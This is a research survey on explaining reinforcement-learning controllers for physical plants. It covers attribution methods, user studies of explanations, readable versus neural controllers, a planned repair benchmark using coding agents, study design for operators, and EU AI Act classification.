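Xiong and colleagues also describe a case that gives better evidence of TabularSHAP's practical value. A computer-controlled fighter in one of NetEase's games kept repeating a basic attack instead of following it with a special one. The attribution showed that the network's input marked the special attack as unavailable, and engineers traced this to a programming error. This is a single case, and nobody measured how long the engineers would have taken to find the error without the explanation.

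These rankings are from February 2024 and cover seven methods at default settings, so they are not a guide to the best method today. Later papers use other kinds of test. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods on hand-built networks whose workings are known in advance, but does not cover reinforcement learning. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* cites XRL-Bench but scores explanations by the repairs they lead to. *ReShap* (2026) builds readable policies from SHAP values, compares their performance with that of the original networks, and measures how clear and trustworthy people find them. *BXRL* (2026) still describes the field's lack of evaluation as well documented.

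### Pressure and flow

Masking is especially awkward in physical plant, where the laws of physics link the inputs. Suppose a pump pushes water through a valve with a fixed opening, and the controller receives the pressure p across the valve in bar and the flow q in litres per minute. With invented numbers, let q = 10√p. In normal operation the pressure lies between 4 and 9 bar, and the flow between 20 and 30 litres per minute. An experimenter tests an attribution for the state with 9 bar and 30 litres per minute:

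| Change | Pressure | Flow | Possible with the pipe and valve intact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 30 | Yes |
| Pressure set to zero | 0 | 30 | No, without pressure there is no flow |
| Flow set to zero | 9 | 0 | No, 9 bar gives 30 |
| Pressure taken from another moment | 4 | 30 | No, 4 bar gives 20 |
| Slight noise in the pressure | 9.1 | 30 | Almost, 9.1 bar gives 30.2 |
| Both taken from another moment | 4 | 20 | Yes |

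With the pressure at zero and the flow at 30, the network might stop the pump. Under the masking test, this would count as proof that the network's output depends on pressure. But high flow without pressure looks like a burst pipe, and the network's response to a burst pipe does not explain why it ran the pump at a certain speed on an ordinary day. The noise test uses inputs much closer to possible states, but it measures only the effect of small changes, so it can miss an input that matters only when it crosses a threshold far from its current value.

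Researchers who study abnormal states make the same changes on purpose. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar states, sets inputs to zero to simulate failed sensors and shuffles input values over time to break the links between inputs. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that normal data rarely contain exact zeros for the inputs it masks, so the resulting states lie far outside normal operation. Zero-masking is therefore a reasonable test of what happens when the pressure sensor fails, but a poor test of the controller's reasons while the sensor works.

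Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that a policy has no reason to treat a placeholder as missing information unless its training taught it to. They instead average the policy's actions over the states that it visits and that match the known inputs:

μ(s_C, a) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

Here C is the set of known inputs, s_C their values, and π(S, a) the probability that the policy chooses action a in state S. This formula avoids impossible states. But if the flow is known to be 30 litres, the pressure must be 9 bar, so hiding only the pressure changes nothing. Hiding only the flow changes nothing either. A masking test that used this formula and hid one input at a time would make both look unimportant, although the network needs at least one of them. The experimenter has to change them together,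 for example to 4 bar and 20 litres. This shows how much the pair matters, but not which sensor the network relies on.

Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only changes in the action, which may not affect the result. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a car at a junction with two equally long routes to its destination. The road sign determines which way the car turns but not how far it drives. In the heated room, masking the outdoor temperature might change the heater power on a mild night without noticeably affecting cost or comfort. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes tests that measure the loss of performance instead, so such harmless changes would not affect their results.

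"Faithful attribution" also has more than one accepted meaning. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several non-equivalent tests, including one that checks whether the shares add up to the change in output from the baseline. Methods designed to satisfy that condition pass automatically, so the test cannot show which of them is better.

Neither XRL-Bench nor Kohler and colleagues' comparison includes an operating plant, so neither shows how much impossible states distort the tests on real equipment. *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021), a study of a real robot arm, suggests that the effect can be large. It explains a neural controller that moves a lever to a target angle. The controller's eight inputs include three joint angles and the distances from the gripper to the lever, and the joint angles largely determine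 the distances.

Remman and colleagues compared ordinary SHAP with causal SHAP, which also counts the effect of one input on another. When the arm pulled the lever, ordinary SHAP gave the two distances more than half of the total attribution for three of the four actions. Causal SHAP gave more weight to the joint angles, even though the network and its decisions were the same.

The researchers prefer causal SHAP because it agrees better with human intuition, but it did not always match intuition. When the arm grasped the lever, causal SHAP ranked the lever's angle lowest overall, which they found curious because the arm needs to know where the lever is. They also had to specify by hand which inputs affect which, and the software required them to include a link from the joints to the gripper opening, even though that link may not exist.

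## Tests with people and by repair of faulty agents

Remman and colleagues preferred one attribution to another partly because it agreed with their intuition, but people may learn nothing from an explanation that looks sensible. Researchers can check whether people have learned anything by asking them questions that have right answers. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people what a game-playing agent was trying to achieve. They were right 53.0% of the time with the best of four explanations and 22.5% with the worst, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

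### Identifying an agent's goal

The game was *Ms. Pac-Man*, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating an energy pill, the player can briefly eat the ghosts too. Towers and colleagues trained a separate neural network for each of four goals. One network earned a point for each dot, and another earned a point for each energy pill or ghost. A third earned half a point for every time step it stayed alive. The fourth lost half a point for every time step, so its best strategy was to die quickly.

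Participants recruited online saw a moment from a game and an explanation of one network's behaviour, then chose which of the four goals that network had. Everyone answered four questions for each kind of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct | Correct when confident | Reported understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar moment | Video of what the network did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
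| Expected rewards | Text and a graph of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | The game image with the parts that most influenced its next action highlighted | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video clearly beat guessing for all four goals, with accuracies from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The expected rewards helped mainly with one goal, dying, which participants recognised 50.5% of the time because only that network's expected rewards were negative. For the other three goals they averaged about 30%.

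A description of the next action often fits several goals. An operator of the heated room who learns that the heater will run at 2 kW at five in the morning can't tell whether the controller is saving money before a price rise or keeping the room warm. Participants who saw only the next action did best on the network whose goal was survival, with 46.5% correct. But they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers, so some of this success came from favouring that answer whatever they saw.

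With the saliency map, participants' most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, they most often thought that the network whose goal was to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues explain that a saliency map works only if the parts of the image that people think matter for a goal are the ones the network relies on. The map also doesn't show how a highlighted object affects the network's actions, so a highlighted ghost could be one that the network is fleeing, hunting or deliberately running into. The overall accuracy of 22.5% is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to prove that participants did worse than chance, so the evidence that the map misled them is the pattern of their mistakes.

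The study has no condition without an explanation, so the video's success is harder to interpret. The video shows the network playing, and an ordinary recording might have worked just as well. In a plant, the equivalent baseline would be a chart of past temperatures and heater power, which operators usually already have. Towers and colleagues report that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and they would add attention checks if they repeated the study.

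### Confidence and understanding

Participants' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only for the video, where they were right in 31% of the answers they marked "unconfident" and 60% of those they marked "very confident". With the saliency map, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers but no more accurate than chance. With the description of the next action, they were right in only 21% of their 48 very confident answers.

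Participants' ratings of how well they understood the explanations were also a poor guide to how accurately they answered. They rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although it led to far fewer correct answers. The expected rewards came second in accuracy but last in reported understanding. A study that measured only reported understanding would therefore have rated the description of the next action, which was nearly useless, about as highly as the video, which was the best explanation.

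### Combining two explanations

Two earlier studies compared explanation methods used alone and in combination. Both used a simulated car on a motorway that earned points for driving fast, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of these the car's neural network gave more weight.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested reward decomposition and HIGHLIGHTS, which selects important moments. Each participant saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without a chart of the decomposed rewards. After exclusions, 127 people took part in the driving study and 159 in a similar one with *Ms. Pac-Man*. Reward decomposition improved accuracy in both studies, while HIGHLIGHTS did so only in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Combining the two was no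 better overall than reward decomposition with random moments.

The combination did seem to help when the network's preferences were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, participants were right 55% of the time with reward decomposition and HIGHLIGHTS, and 44% with reward decomposition and random moments. Without reward decomposition, they were right 26% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random moments. These groups were small, and the uncertainty ranges for the two best results overlap widely.

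Reward decomposition had an advantage in this test because the question was which kind of reward the network preferred, and the chart nearly gives the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. The groups also differed in that those with the charts saw still images and those without saw videos.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, paired reward decomposition with a method called COViz. COViz forces the car to take its second-best action once, lets the network drive on from there for seven steps, and shows the result next to what the car really did. In a first study each of 115 participants saw one type of explanation, and in a second each of 49 participants saw all three types. These are the average shares of correct answers:

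| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of selected moments only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

The combination was clearly best in both studies. In the second, participants always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped them, but the first study did not have this problem and gave nearly the same result. Amitai and colleagues write that each method alone also beat guessing, which is right if participants could answer "no preference", as they could in Septon and colleagues' study, but not if they had to choose between two options.

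An engineer could build the same combination for the heated room by showing the decomposed reward next to a simulation of the room's temperature under the chosen action and the alternative.

In the second study, the combination helped participants most, but 26 of the 49 ranked it last among the three explanations. One called it too confusing. Twenty-eight ranked COViz first, although it had led to the fewest correct answers. In the first study, the group that saw only the summary was the least accurate and gave the highest average satisfaction rating, but the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

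### Readable controllers against neural networks

All of these studies compare explanations of neural networks. Far fewer have asked people to work with a readable controller as well.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three controllers for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. Participants traced by hand what each controller would do in five states. They were faster with the tree and the rule list than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable and usable, even though the researchers had simplified the network by reducing each weight to one of two values. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The paper reports ratings and times, but not how many actions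 the participants got right.

Balancing the pole also suited the tree, which earned 499.5 points, almost the same as the best network's 500. But for landing a spacecraft, the readable tree averaged −88 points and the network 88, so an engineer who chose the tree for its readability would have had a much worse controller.

Some of the same researchers later ran a similar test on driving. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained small decision trees with a linear formula at each leaf. They asked 34 people to calculate a car's acceleration and lane change from a tree, a written version of a tree and a neural network. Each person did this for three traffic situations per controller, so they calculated six outputs for each. Participants got more outputs right with the tree than with the network. They were faster with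 both the tree and the written version than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The tree and the written version did not differ significantly, and adding a picture of the traffic did not clearly help.

The same paper measured how well the controllers drive. On a simulated stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan, the best tree did as well as the networks over ten test drives:

| | Tree with four leaves | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
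|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 49 | 46 | 862 | 71,426 |
| Average return | 911 | 907 | 901 | 897 |
| Unsafe lane changes | 0 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Near-collisions (extreme braking) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tree in the table is the best of five that Paleja and colleagues tested. Another tree with four leaves, whose formulas used one input each instead of two, made 30 unsafe lane changes. A readable controller can therefore drive well or badly depending on small design choices.

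This study comes close to the comparison the field lacks, because it measures both how the controllers perform and what people can do with them. But participants only did arithmetic, and someone who correctly calculates an acceleration may have no idea why the car is speeding up. An engineer would normally study a network with a method such as SHAP or reward decomposition, not by multiplying out its weights. Neither Silva's nor Paleja's participants had any such explanation of the network, so the two studies show that a small tree is easier to calculate by hand than an unexplained network, but not that it is easier to understand than an explained one.

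Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested a more realistic use of a controller. They had 50 people play a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI partner make soups together. Some participants had a black-box partner, and others had a partner controlled by a readable tree, which some of them could edit between rounds. Teams with a black-box partner performed better than teams with a tree. Among the teams with a tree, those who could edit it improved more than those who could not. Every approach did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for working together.

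This result does not show that readability harms a team. Paleja and colleagues found black-box partners easier to train, so those partners may have been better at the cooking task. The tree was also less predictable than it looked, because each leaf held probabilities for several actions and the partner sampled from them. The benefit of editing suggests that being able to change a controller may matter as much as being able to read it. In the heated room, an operator whose heater came on too early could move a threshold in a tree, but could not make such a change to a network's weights.

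A limited search found no comparable study in which plant operators worked with both a readable controller and a neural one. The studies of goals and preferences recruited members of the public online, who spent minutes with an unfamiliar agent. Operators may have years of experience with their plant. They might learn more from an attribution because they know which sensors tend to fail, or they might not need it because they can already see the problem on a chart. They also usually know what a controller is for, and want to know whether it is doing its job at a given moment. The accuracies from *Ms. Pac-Man* are therefore unlikely to predict operators' performance well. The weak link between feeling informed and being right is more likely than those accuracies to carry over to operators, since it appeared in several studies with different tasks and explanations, but nobody in those studies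 had an operator's training.

### Finding a fault

An engineer often wants an explanation because something has gone wrong. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested whether explanations help non-experts identify a flawed agent. They used two agents that play the video game *Space Invaders*, one of which could not see the position of its own ship. Participants tried to pick out the flawed agent with and without images of how the game would have had to differ for the agent to act differently. According to Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, the images raised the share of correct answers from 57% to 90%.

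Other tasks have been harder. *ACTER* (2024) explains a failure by showing which earlier actions would have prevented it. In a study with 60 participants, these explanations did not help non-experts diagnose and correct failures better than explanations that named the action to change without giving an alternative. Participants had to follow a longer chain of events, as an operator would if a room was cold at seven because of a decision at five. *RACCER* (2023) tested predictions of single actions in a study with 153 participants, and those who saw its explanations were 76.19% accurate. People who can predict an agent's next action may not be able to find the cause of a failure.

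### Scoring explanations by repairs

Rachum and colleagues propose measuring whether an explanation helps someone repair a faulty controller. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs) does the repairs. It receives a deliberately broken controller and one explanation method. It can read the source code, run experiments, retrain the controller and use the explanation method as often as its budget allows, for example to test a new idea about the fault. It has no internet access, and a separate program that it cannot change tests the repaired controller.

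The repair score is

score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

where P_broken is the performance of the broken controller, P_post its performance after the repair, and P_clean the performance of a controller that never had the fault. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. Nobody judges whether the coding agent named the right cause.

A capable coding agent may repair many faults without help, so the benchmark includes a baseline in which it has no explanation method. At the other extreme is a control that Rachum and colleagues call the "cheat oracle", in which the coding agent is told in plain words what is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy cooling controller earns −50 and a broken one −90:

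| Help for the coding agent | Performance after repair | Repair score | Gain over no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation method | −70 | 0.50 | – |
| Reward decomposition | −60 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Saliency map | −78 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Description of the fault | −54 | 0.90 | +0.40 |

The last column gives the main result for each method, which excludes what the coding agent could have done by itself. The description of the fault may not lead to a perfect score, because a known fault can still be hard to fix. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of method and fault. They expect some methods to have a negative effect, because a true observation about a controller can distract from the cause of its failure.

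Two of the planned tasks resemble physical plant. One is the cooling of a data centre, with a simplified model of server racks, cooling units and the weather. Its reward covers energy cost, safe temperatures and wear on the equipment. The other is a network of traffic lights, with a reward based on delays, throughput and queues. Their faults include:

- a cooling controller trained on summer weather but used in winter
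- a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high
- a cooling controller that switches its targets back and forth to save energy at each moment while violating temperature limits over longer periods
- a traffic controller trained outside peak hours but used in the rush hour
- a traffic controller that switches its signals back and forth to increase throughput while the queues grow

With the sensor fault, an accurate explanation could mislead the coding agent. Suppose the racks are at 22 °C but the sensor reads 27 °C, so the controller wastes energy by cooling far more than necessary. A feature attribution would probably rank the temperature reading first, which is correct but would also be true of a healthy controller. The coding agent might then retrain the network to react less to temperature, when it only needed to subtract 5 °C from the reading.

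This fault would have to appear after training, because a network trained with the wrong reading could learn to compensate for it. Rachum and colleagues plan to put the error in the code that passes the temperature to the controller, and the coding agent can read that code. If the agent finds a line that adds 5 degrees, it doesn't need an explanation of the controller. A technician with a faulty sensor would instead have to compare its reading with another thermometer's. The controllers trained for the wrong season or time of day are better tests in this respect, because their code contains no error.

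EvalXRL is a design with no results yet, and a search of preprints from August 2026 onwards found no pilot. The first round would include three or four explanation methods, starting with reward decomposition and counterfactuals. The planned benchmark includes trees extracted from the network, but only as explanations of that network. It does not include a controller that was readable from the start, so it could not show whether such a controller is easier to repair.

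The most serious doubt about the design is whether explanations that help a language model also help an engineer. Rachum and colleagues argue that a method which fails to help the model is unlikely to help a person, although one that helps the model may still be useless to people. They would therefore use the benchmark to filter out weak methods before testing the rest with people. But the best explanation in the *Ms. Pac-Man* study was a video, and a coding agent that works mainly with text might get little from it, so the filter could reject a method that works well for people. A method could also help the model but not an engineer, because the model can read thousands of attributions that no engineer would have time for.

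To check how well the two agree, Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 people who have software experience. This would test whether the results apply to programmers, but a plant operator has different knowledge and usually cannot retrain the controller. They also note that coding agents increasingly do debugging work, so a method that helps only coding agents could still be useful. In a physical plant, though, an engineer may have to approve the repair before the controller runs again, and she would need an explanation she can follow.

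## What a fair comparison of white-box and black-box controllers would require

Paleja and colleagues came close to a fair comparison, but they gave participants no explanation of the neural network and asked them only to do arithmetic. A fairer study would give operators an explanation of each kind of controller and ask them to find faults in a plant it controls. It would also have to rule out several wrong conclusions that earlier comparisons did not.

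### The same plant and comparable performance

Both controllers should run the same plant with the same sensors and disturbances. Otherwise a researcher might credit a controller with an advantage that came from an easier plant or better information. Suppose the network for the heated room receives a signal when a window is open and the decision tree does not. Operators might then recognise open windows more often with the network, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that networks are easier to understand.

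The nine plants of Song and colleagues meet this requirement, since each has two controllers for the same task. For power grids, *RL2Grid* (Donti, 2025) presents a benchmark developed with grid operators and built on a French simulator. It has standard tasks, states, actions and rewards, and includes rules that operators use in practice. Such a rule might serve as the readable alternative to a neural network.

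Even when two controllers face the same disturbances, the systems they control can be in different states. If someone opens a window at six, one controller may already have warmed the room to 22 °C while the other has held it at 21 °C. The researcher should still open the window at the same time in both runs and accept the difference in temperature, because it results from the controllers' actions.

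The controllers should also perform about equally well. Otherwise, a researcher who measured only people's predictions might recommend a simple thermostat that is expensive to run. The researcher could train trees and networks of several sizes, then choose a tree and a network whose costs and cold hours over the same winter differ by no more than, say, 3%. If no pair is that close, the researcher can report the trade-off, for instance that the tree costs 5% more but operators find more of its faults. A distilled tree has to control the plant itself in this test because, in Bewley's distinction, it is being tested as a replacement for the network rather than an explanation of it.

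### Explaining the conventional controller too

A conventional white-box controller needs explaining too, because operators often need to know things that its formula does not show. Researchers can easily overlook this because they may assume that such a controller explains itself.

Suppose the PI law controls the heated room, and the temperature sensor has drifted until it reads 1.5 degrees too low. The integral term raises the heater power until the sensor reads 21 °C, when the room is actually at 22.5 °C. The control panel shows an error of zero, and the only visible sign of the fault is that the heater uses 1.75 kW, when 1.6 kW should be enough at 5 °C outside. An operator who knew the formula could still miss this, because the law is working as designed. A useful explanation would show the power that each term supplies and compare it with the usual amount in similar weather. The same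 display would have shown that error accumulated during the hours the window was open was keeping the heater at full power in a warm room.

A predictive controller chooses its actions by solving an optimisation problem that the operator does not see. If it runs the heater at 2 kW in a warm room at five in the morning, the reason could be a forecast price rise, a forecast cold spell or a wrong value for heat loss in its model. An operator can read the model and the cost function and still not know which. Showing the controller's plan next to the cost of waiting another hour would help the operator tell these reasons apart.

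Leaving out this explanation can reverse a study's result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators diagnose these shares of faults correctly:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller | 50% | 75% |
| Neural network | 40% | 65% |

The predictive controller scores 10 points higher than the network both with and without an explanation, and an explanation adds 25 points for either controller. A researcher who explained only the network would compare its 65% with the predictive controller's 50% and wrongly conclude that the network was easier to understand.

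A white-box controller may still need an explanation, but its readable form helps because the explanation can be exact. The terms of a PI law add up to the heater power, whereas a network's expected rewards are estimates that may be wrong. The researcher should also put as much work into explaining the conventional controller as into explaining the network, because a hastily designed display would be as weak a baseline as an untuned PID law.

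### Baselines, known faults and decisions

Some participants should receive no explanation, so that the researcher does not credit explanations with diagnoses that operators would have made anyway. Every participant should have charts of all the controller's inputs. If only the explanation showed the price forecast, for example, its benefit might come from the forecast alone.

The researcher should plant the faults, as EvalXRL plans to do, so that each diagnosis has a right answer. Otherwise an explanation could pass the test just by sounding plausible. Some cases should have no fault. If every case had one, an explanation that merely made people suspicious would seem to improve their diagnoses.

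The study should measure participants' decisions rather than their preferences, since participants in earlier studies often preferred explanations that helped them less. After giving a diagnosis, each participant could leave the controller alone, override it or call a technician. The simulator would then continue from that decision and calculate the cost and the cold hours. The decision matters as well as the diagnosis because an operator can identify a fault correctly and still make things worse by overriding the controller.

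### Operators, engineers and safety assessors

An explanation that helps one person may be useless to another. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, where one working group discussed a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a traffic message about an accident. An automotive engineer could understand the detour from a log of such messages, but an ordinary driver would need something simpler, such as a symbol on the map.

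The group therefore defined explanation relative to a target group. A representation of some information explains a phenomenon to a target group if it makes any representative member understand the phenomenon. By this definition, no controller is a white box for everyone. For example, the PI formula can explain to a control engineer why the room reaches its target temperature without explaining to an operator why the heater is at full power.

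The definition doesn't say what counts as understanding, and the group left that question to psychology and cognitive science. The seminar's working group on testing added a goal to the definition and would judge an explanation by what the person achieves with it, such as removing a bug. This version is more useful for an experiment because a researcher can count correct diagnoses. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) also ties explanations to a target group and a goal.

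In a paper for the same seminar, Greenyer (2019), in *Towards Explainable Controller Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists questions that people might ask of an automatically constructed or learned controller. He does not assign them to particular users, but for the heated building they could divide like this:

| Person | Decision | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to intervene now | What is the heater trying to achieve in a warm room? What will it do at seven if the price rises? Can I help it reach the target? |
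| Control engineer | Whether to retune or retrain | Under what conditions does it use full power? Which part of the reward makes it heat at five? When does it struggle to hold the target? |
| Safety assessor | Whether to approve it | Can the building ever reach a temperature at which the pipes freeze? |

The assessor's question covers every state the building could reach, so examples are not enough to answer it. A solver might be able to answer it for a small tree and a simple model of the building. The tree could therefore be the better choice for the assessor even if operators diagnosed more faults with the explained network, and a study with operators cannot show which controller is better for all three.

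*Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* (Wollenstein-Betech, Muise and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that control engineers can use to answer questions of the form "when would the agent do X?" The researchers applied it to a neural network that sets the traffic lights at a simulated crossing. The network's inputs record whether each stretch of the approaching roads has a vehicle in it. The tool combines recorded states and actions into one logical formula, written so that a computer can quickly count the combinations that satisfy it. To estimate how likely an action is when a certain stretch is occupied, the tool keeps only the combinations with a vehicle there and calculates the share with that action.

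Such a share can mislead, because a logical formula includes each combination only once, however often it occurred. Suppose the heater is on in one recorded state and off in three others, but the room is in the first state for 90% of the winter. The tool would calculate a 25% probability that the heater is on.

Operators may need a different kind of answer. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey, argues that data scientists can interpret attributions from SHAP or LIME but that factory operators can rarely act on them. In its example, a system that monitors workers' fatigue, SHAP identified heart rate and the movement of a chest sensor as the main predictors, which doesn't tell a supervisor whether to give someone a break. This is the survey's judgement, not a measured result, and the example concerns monitoring rather than control. However, an operator who learned only that "room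 temperature" was a controller's most important input would have the same difficulty.

Researchers should therefore find out what operators need before they choose an explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) reports that there is no standard way to do this. It quotes a template by Köhl and colleagues that names the system, the target group, the context and the aspect to explain. For the heated building, the requirement might be that the night operator can find out during an alarm why the heater is running at its current power.

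### A study of the heated building

The heated room can represent a small building in a comparison of three controllers: a decision tree, a predictive controller and a neural network. All three should receive the same inputs, including a price forecast. The network described earlier had no forecast, so the researcher would have to retrain it with one.

Each controller appears with and without an explanation, which gives six conditions. All participants also have charts of the inputs and the heater power.

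| Controller | Without explanation | The explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The printed tree | The path to the present action, and the smallest change in the inputs that would alter it |
| Predictive controller | Its room model and cost function | The planned temperatures, and the extra cost of keeping the heater off for an hour |
| Neural network | Its inputs and reward | The expected electricity cost and discomfort of this action and an alternative, with simulated temperatures for both |

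A comparison of the three conditions without explanation would show how much the readable form helps by itself.

In some cases the temperature sensor reads 1.5 degrees too low. The predictive controller's explanation can help reveal this fault. When the reading is 21 °C, the controller's model predicts that 1.6 kW of heating will keep it there. But the room is at 22.5 °C and loses 1.75 kW, so the reading falls to about 20.93 °C after a quarter of an hour. The same gap recurs at every step, and a chart of planned and measured temperatures would show it. The tree's explanation would show only that the reading was below a threshold, which gives no reason to doubt the sensor. A study that tested only sensor drift would therefore favour explanations that include predictions.

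The researcher also has to check that participants can identify the cause from the data they are given. As long as it stays 5 °C outside, a slightly open window that lets out an extra 0.15 kW would produce the same charts as the faulty sensor. At 13 °C, the extra loss through the window would halve, but the sensor error would still add 0.15 kW. Participants therefore need data at both temperatures, or a second thermometer. Otherwise even the best operator could only guess, and the researcher might blame the explanation for their mistakes.

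In other cases the price forecast is wrong. It shows a rise from 10 to 40 cents at seven, but the electricity company has announced that the price will stay low all day because of a public holiday. Every participant finds this announcement in the shift log. The controller heats at 2 kW from five o'clock, which costs 8 cents more before seven than holding the room at 21 °C. This saves only about 6 cents after seven, instead of the 25 it would have saved if the price had risen. An operator who noticed the error should correct the forecast, but overriding the controller would save only about 2 cents. Someone who switched the heater off and let the room go cold would have responded badly to an error they had correctly identified.

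The fault-free cases should include mornings when the price actually rises at seven. On those mornings, the controller behaves at five o'clock just as it does with the wrong forecast, so a participant who treats all early heating as a fault will misdiagnose them. The researcher should choose the main outcome, such as the share of correct diagnoses, before the study begins.

### How many participants

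Suppose participants diagnose 60% of cases correctly without an explanation and 75% with one. If each person gives one answer, the number needed in each group is

n = [ z₁ · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. The result is 152 people per group, or 912 for all six. The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

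| Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 1,471 |
| 60% | 75% | 152 |
| 60% | 90% | 32 |

Testing whether an explanation helps more with one controller than with another requires even more people. Suppose it raises correct diagnoses from 60% to 75% for the network but leaves them at 60% for the tree. A study would need about 317 people in each of four groups to detect that difference.

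Trained operators are scarce by comparison. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) reports interviews with 15 control room operators at Fermilab, a US particle accelerator laboratory. The interviews took several months and covered the operators' work, not explanations, but they give an idea of how many people a researcher might reach at one site. If 15 operators were split into two groups, one person's answer would change a group's result by 12 to 14 points, almost as much as the whole improvement.

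Researchers can reduce the numbers by giving each person several cases. If each person diagnoses m cases, the number needed per group becomes

N = 152 · [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

where ρ measures how similar one person's answers are. If ρ is 0.2, eight cases each reduce the group from 152 people to 46. Further cases help less and less, and no number of them would bring the group below 31. A pilot study would have to estimate ρ.

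Testing the same people with and without explanations helps more, because differences in skill between people largely cancel out. With eight cases in each condition and the same ρ, a study of one controller would need about 17 people if the explanation helped everyone equally. It would need about 25 if the benefit varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 points.

The order of the conditions then matters. In *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), six practitioners wrote three explainability requirements by hand and then three more with a software tool. Because the tool always came second, any gain in speed could be partly due to practice. In the heating study, half the operators should begin with explanations and half without. But an operator who learns from an explanation that heater power can reveal a faulty sensor will still remember this when working without explanations.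 The researcher should therefore also compare the two halves on only their first set of cases, although that comparison needs more people.

A simulator lets researchers plant faults without harming a building and give operators at many sites the same cases. The Fermilab interviews took place by video call, so operators could probably take such a test remotely. But participants in a simulator expect faults, whereas an operator who has had none for months may never open the explanation. A practical approach would be to test many trainees and then repeat the most important comparison with experienced operators. Researchers should keep the two groups' results separate. At Fermilab, new operators work under supervision and experienced ones work alone, so an explanation that helps new operators might only slow down experienced ones.

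### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act gives some plant owners a legal reason to find out what their operators can do. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which it lists in Annex III. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, point 2 of that annex covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The controller of the heated building would probably not count as high-risk. Under the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amends the Act, a system used only for purposes such as optimisation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A heating failure in an office seldom creates such a danger, but a failure of district heating in midwinter might.

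The European Commission's draft guidelines narrow the category further. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, point 2 applies only if the authorities have designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the signals as high-risk, but not one that forecasts electricity demand while other systems handle safety. A system can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance, because its failure could produce carbon monoxide. The guidelines are not binding, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*.

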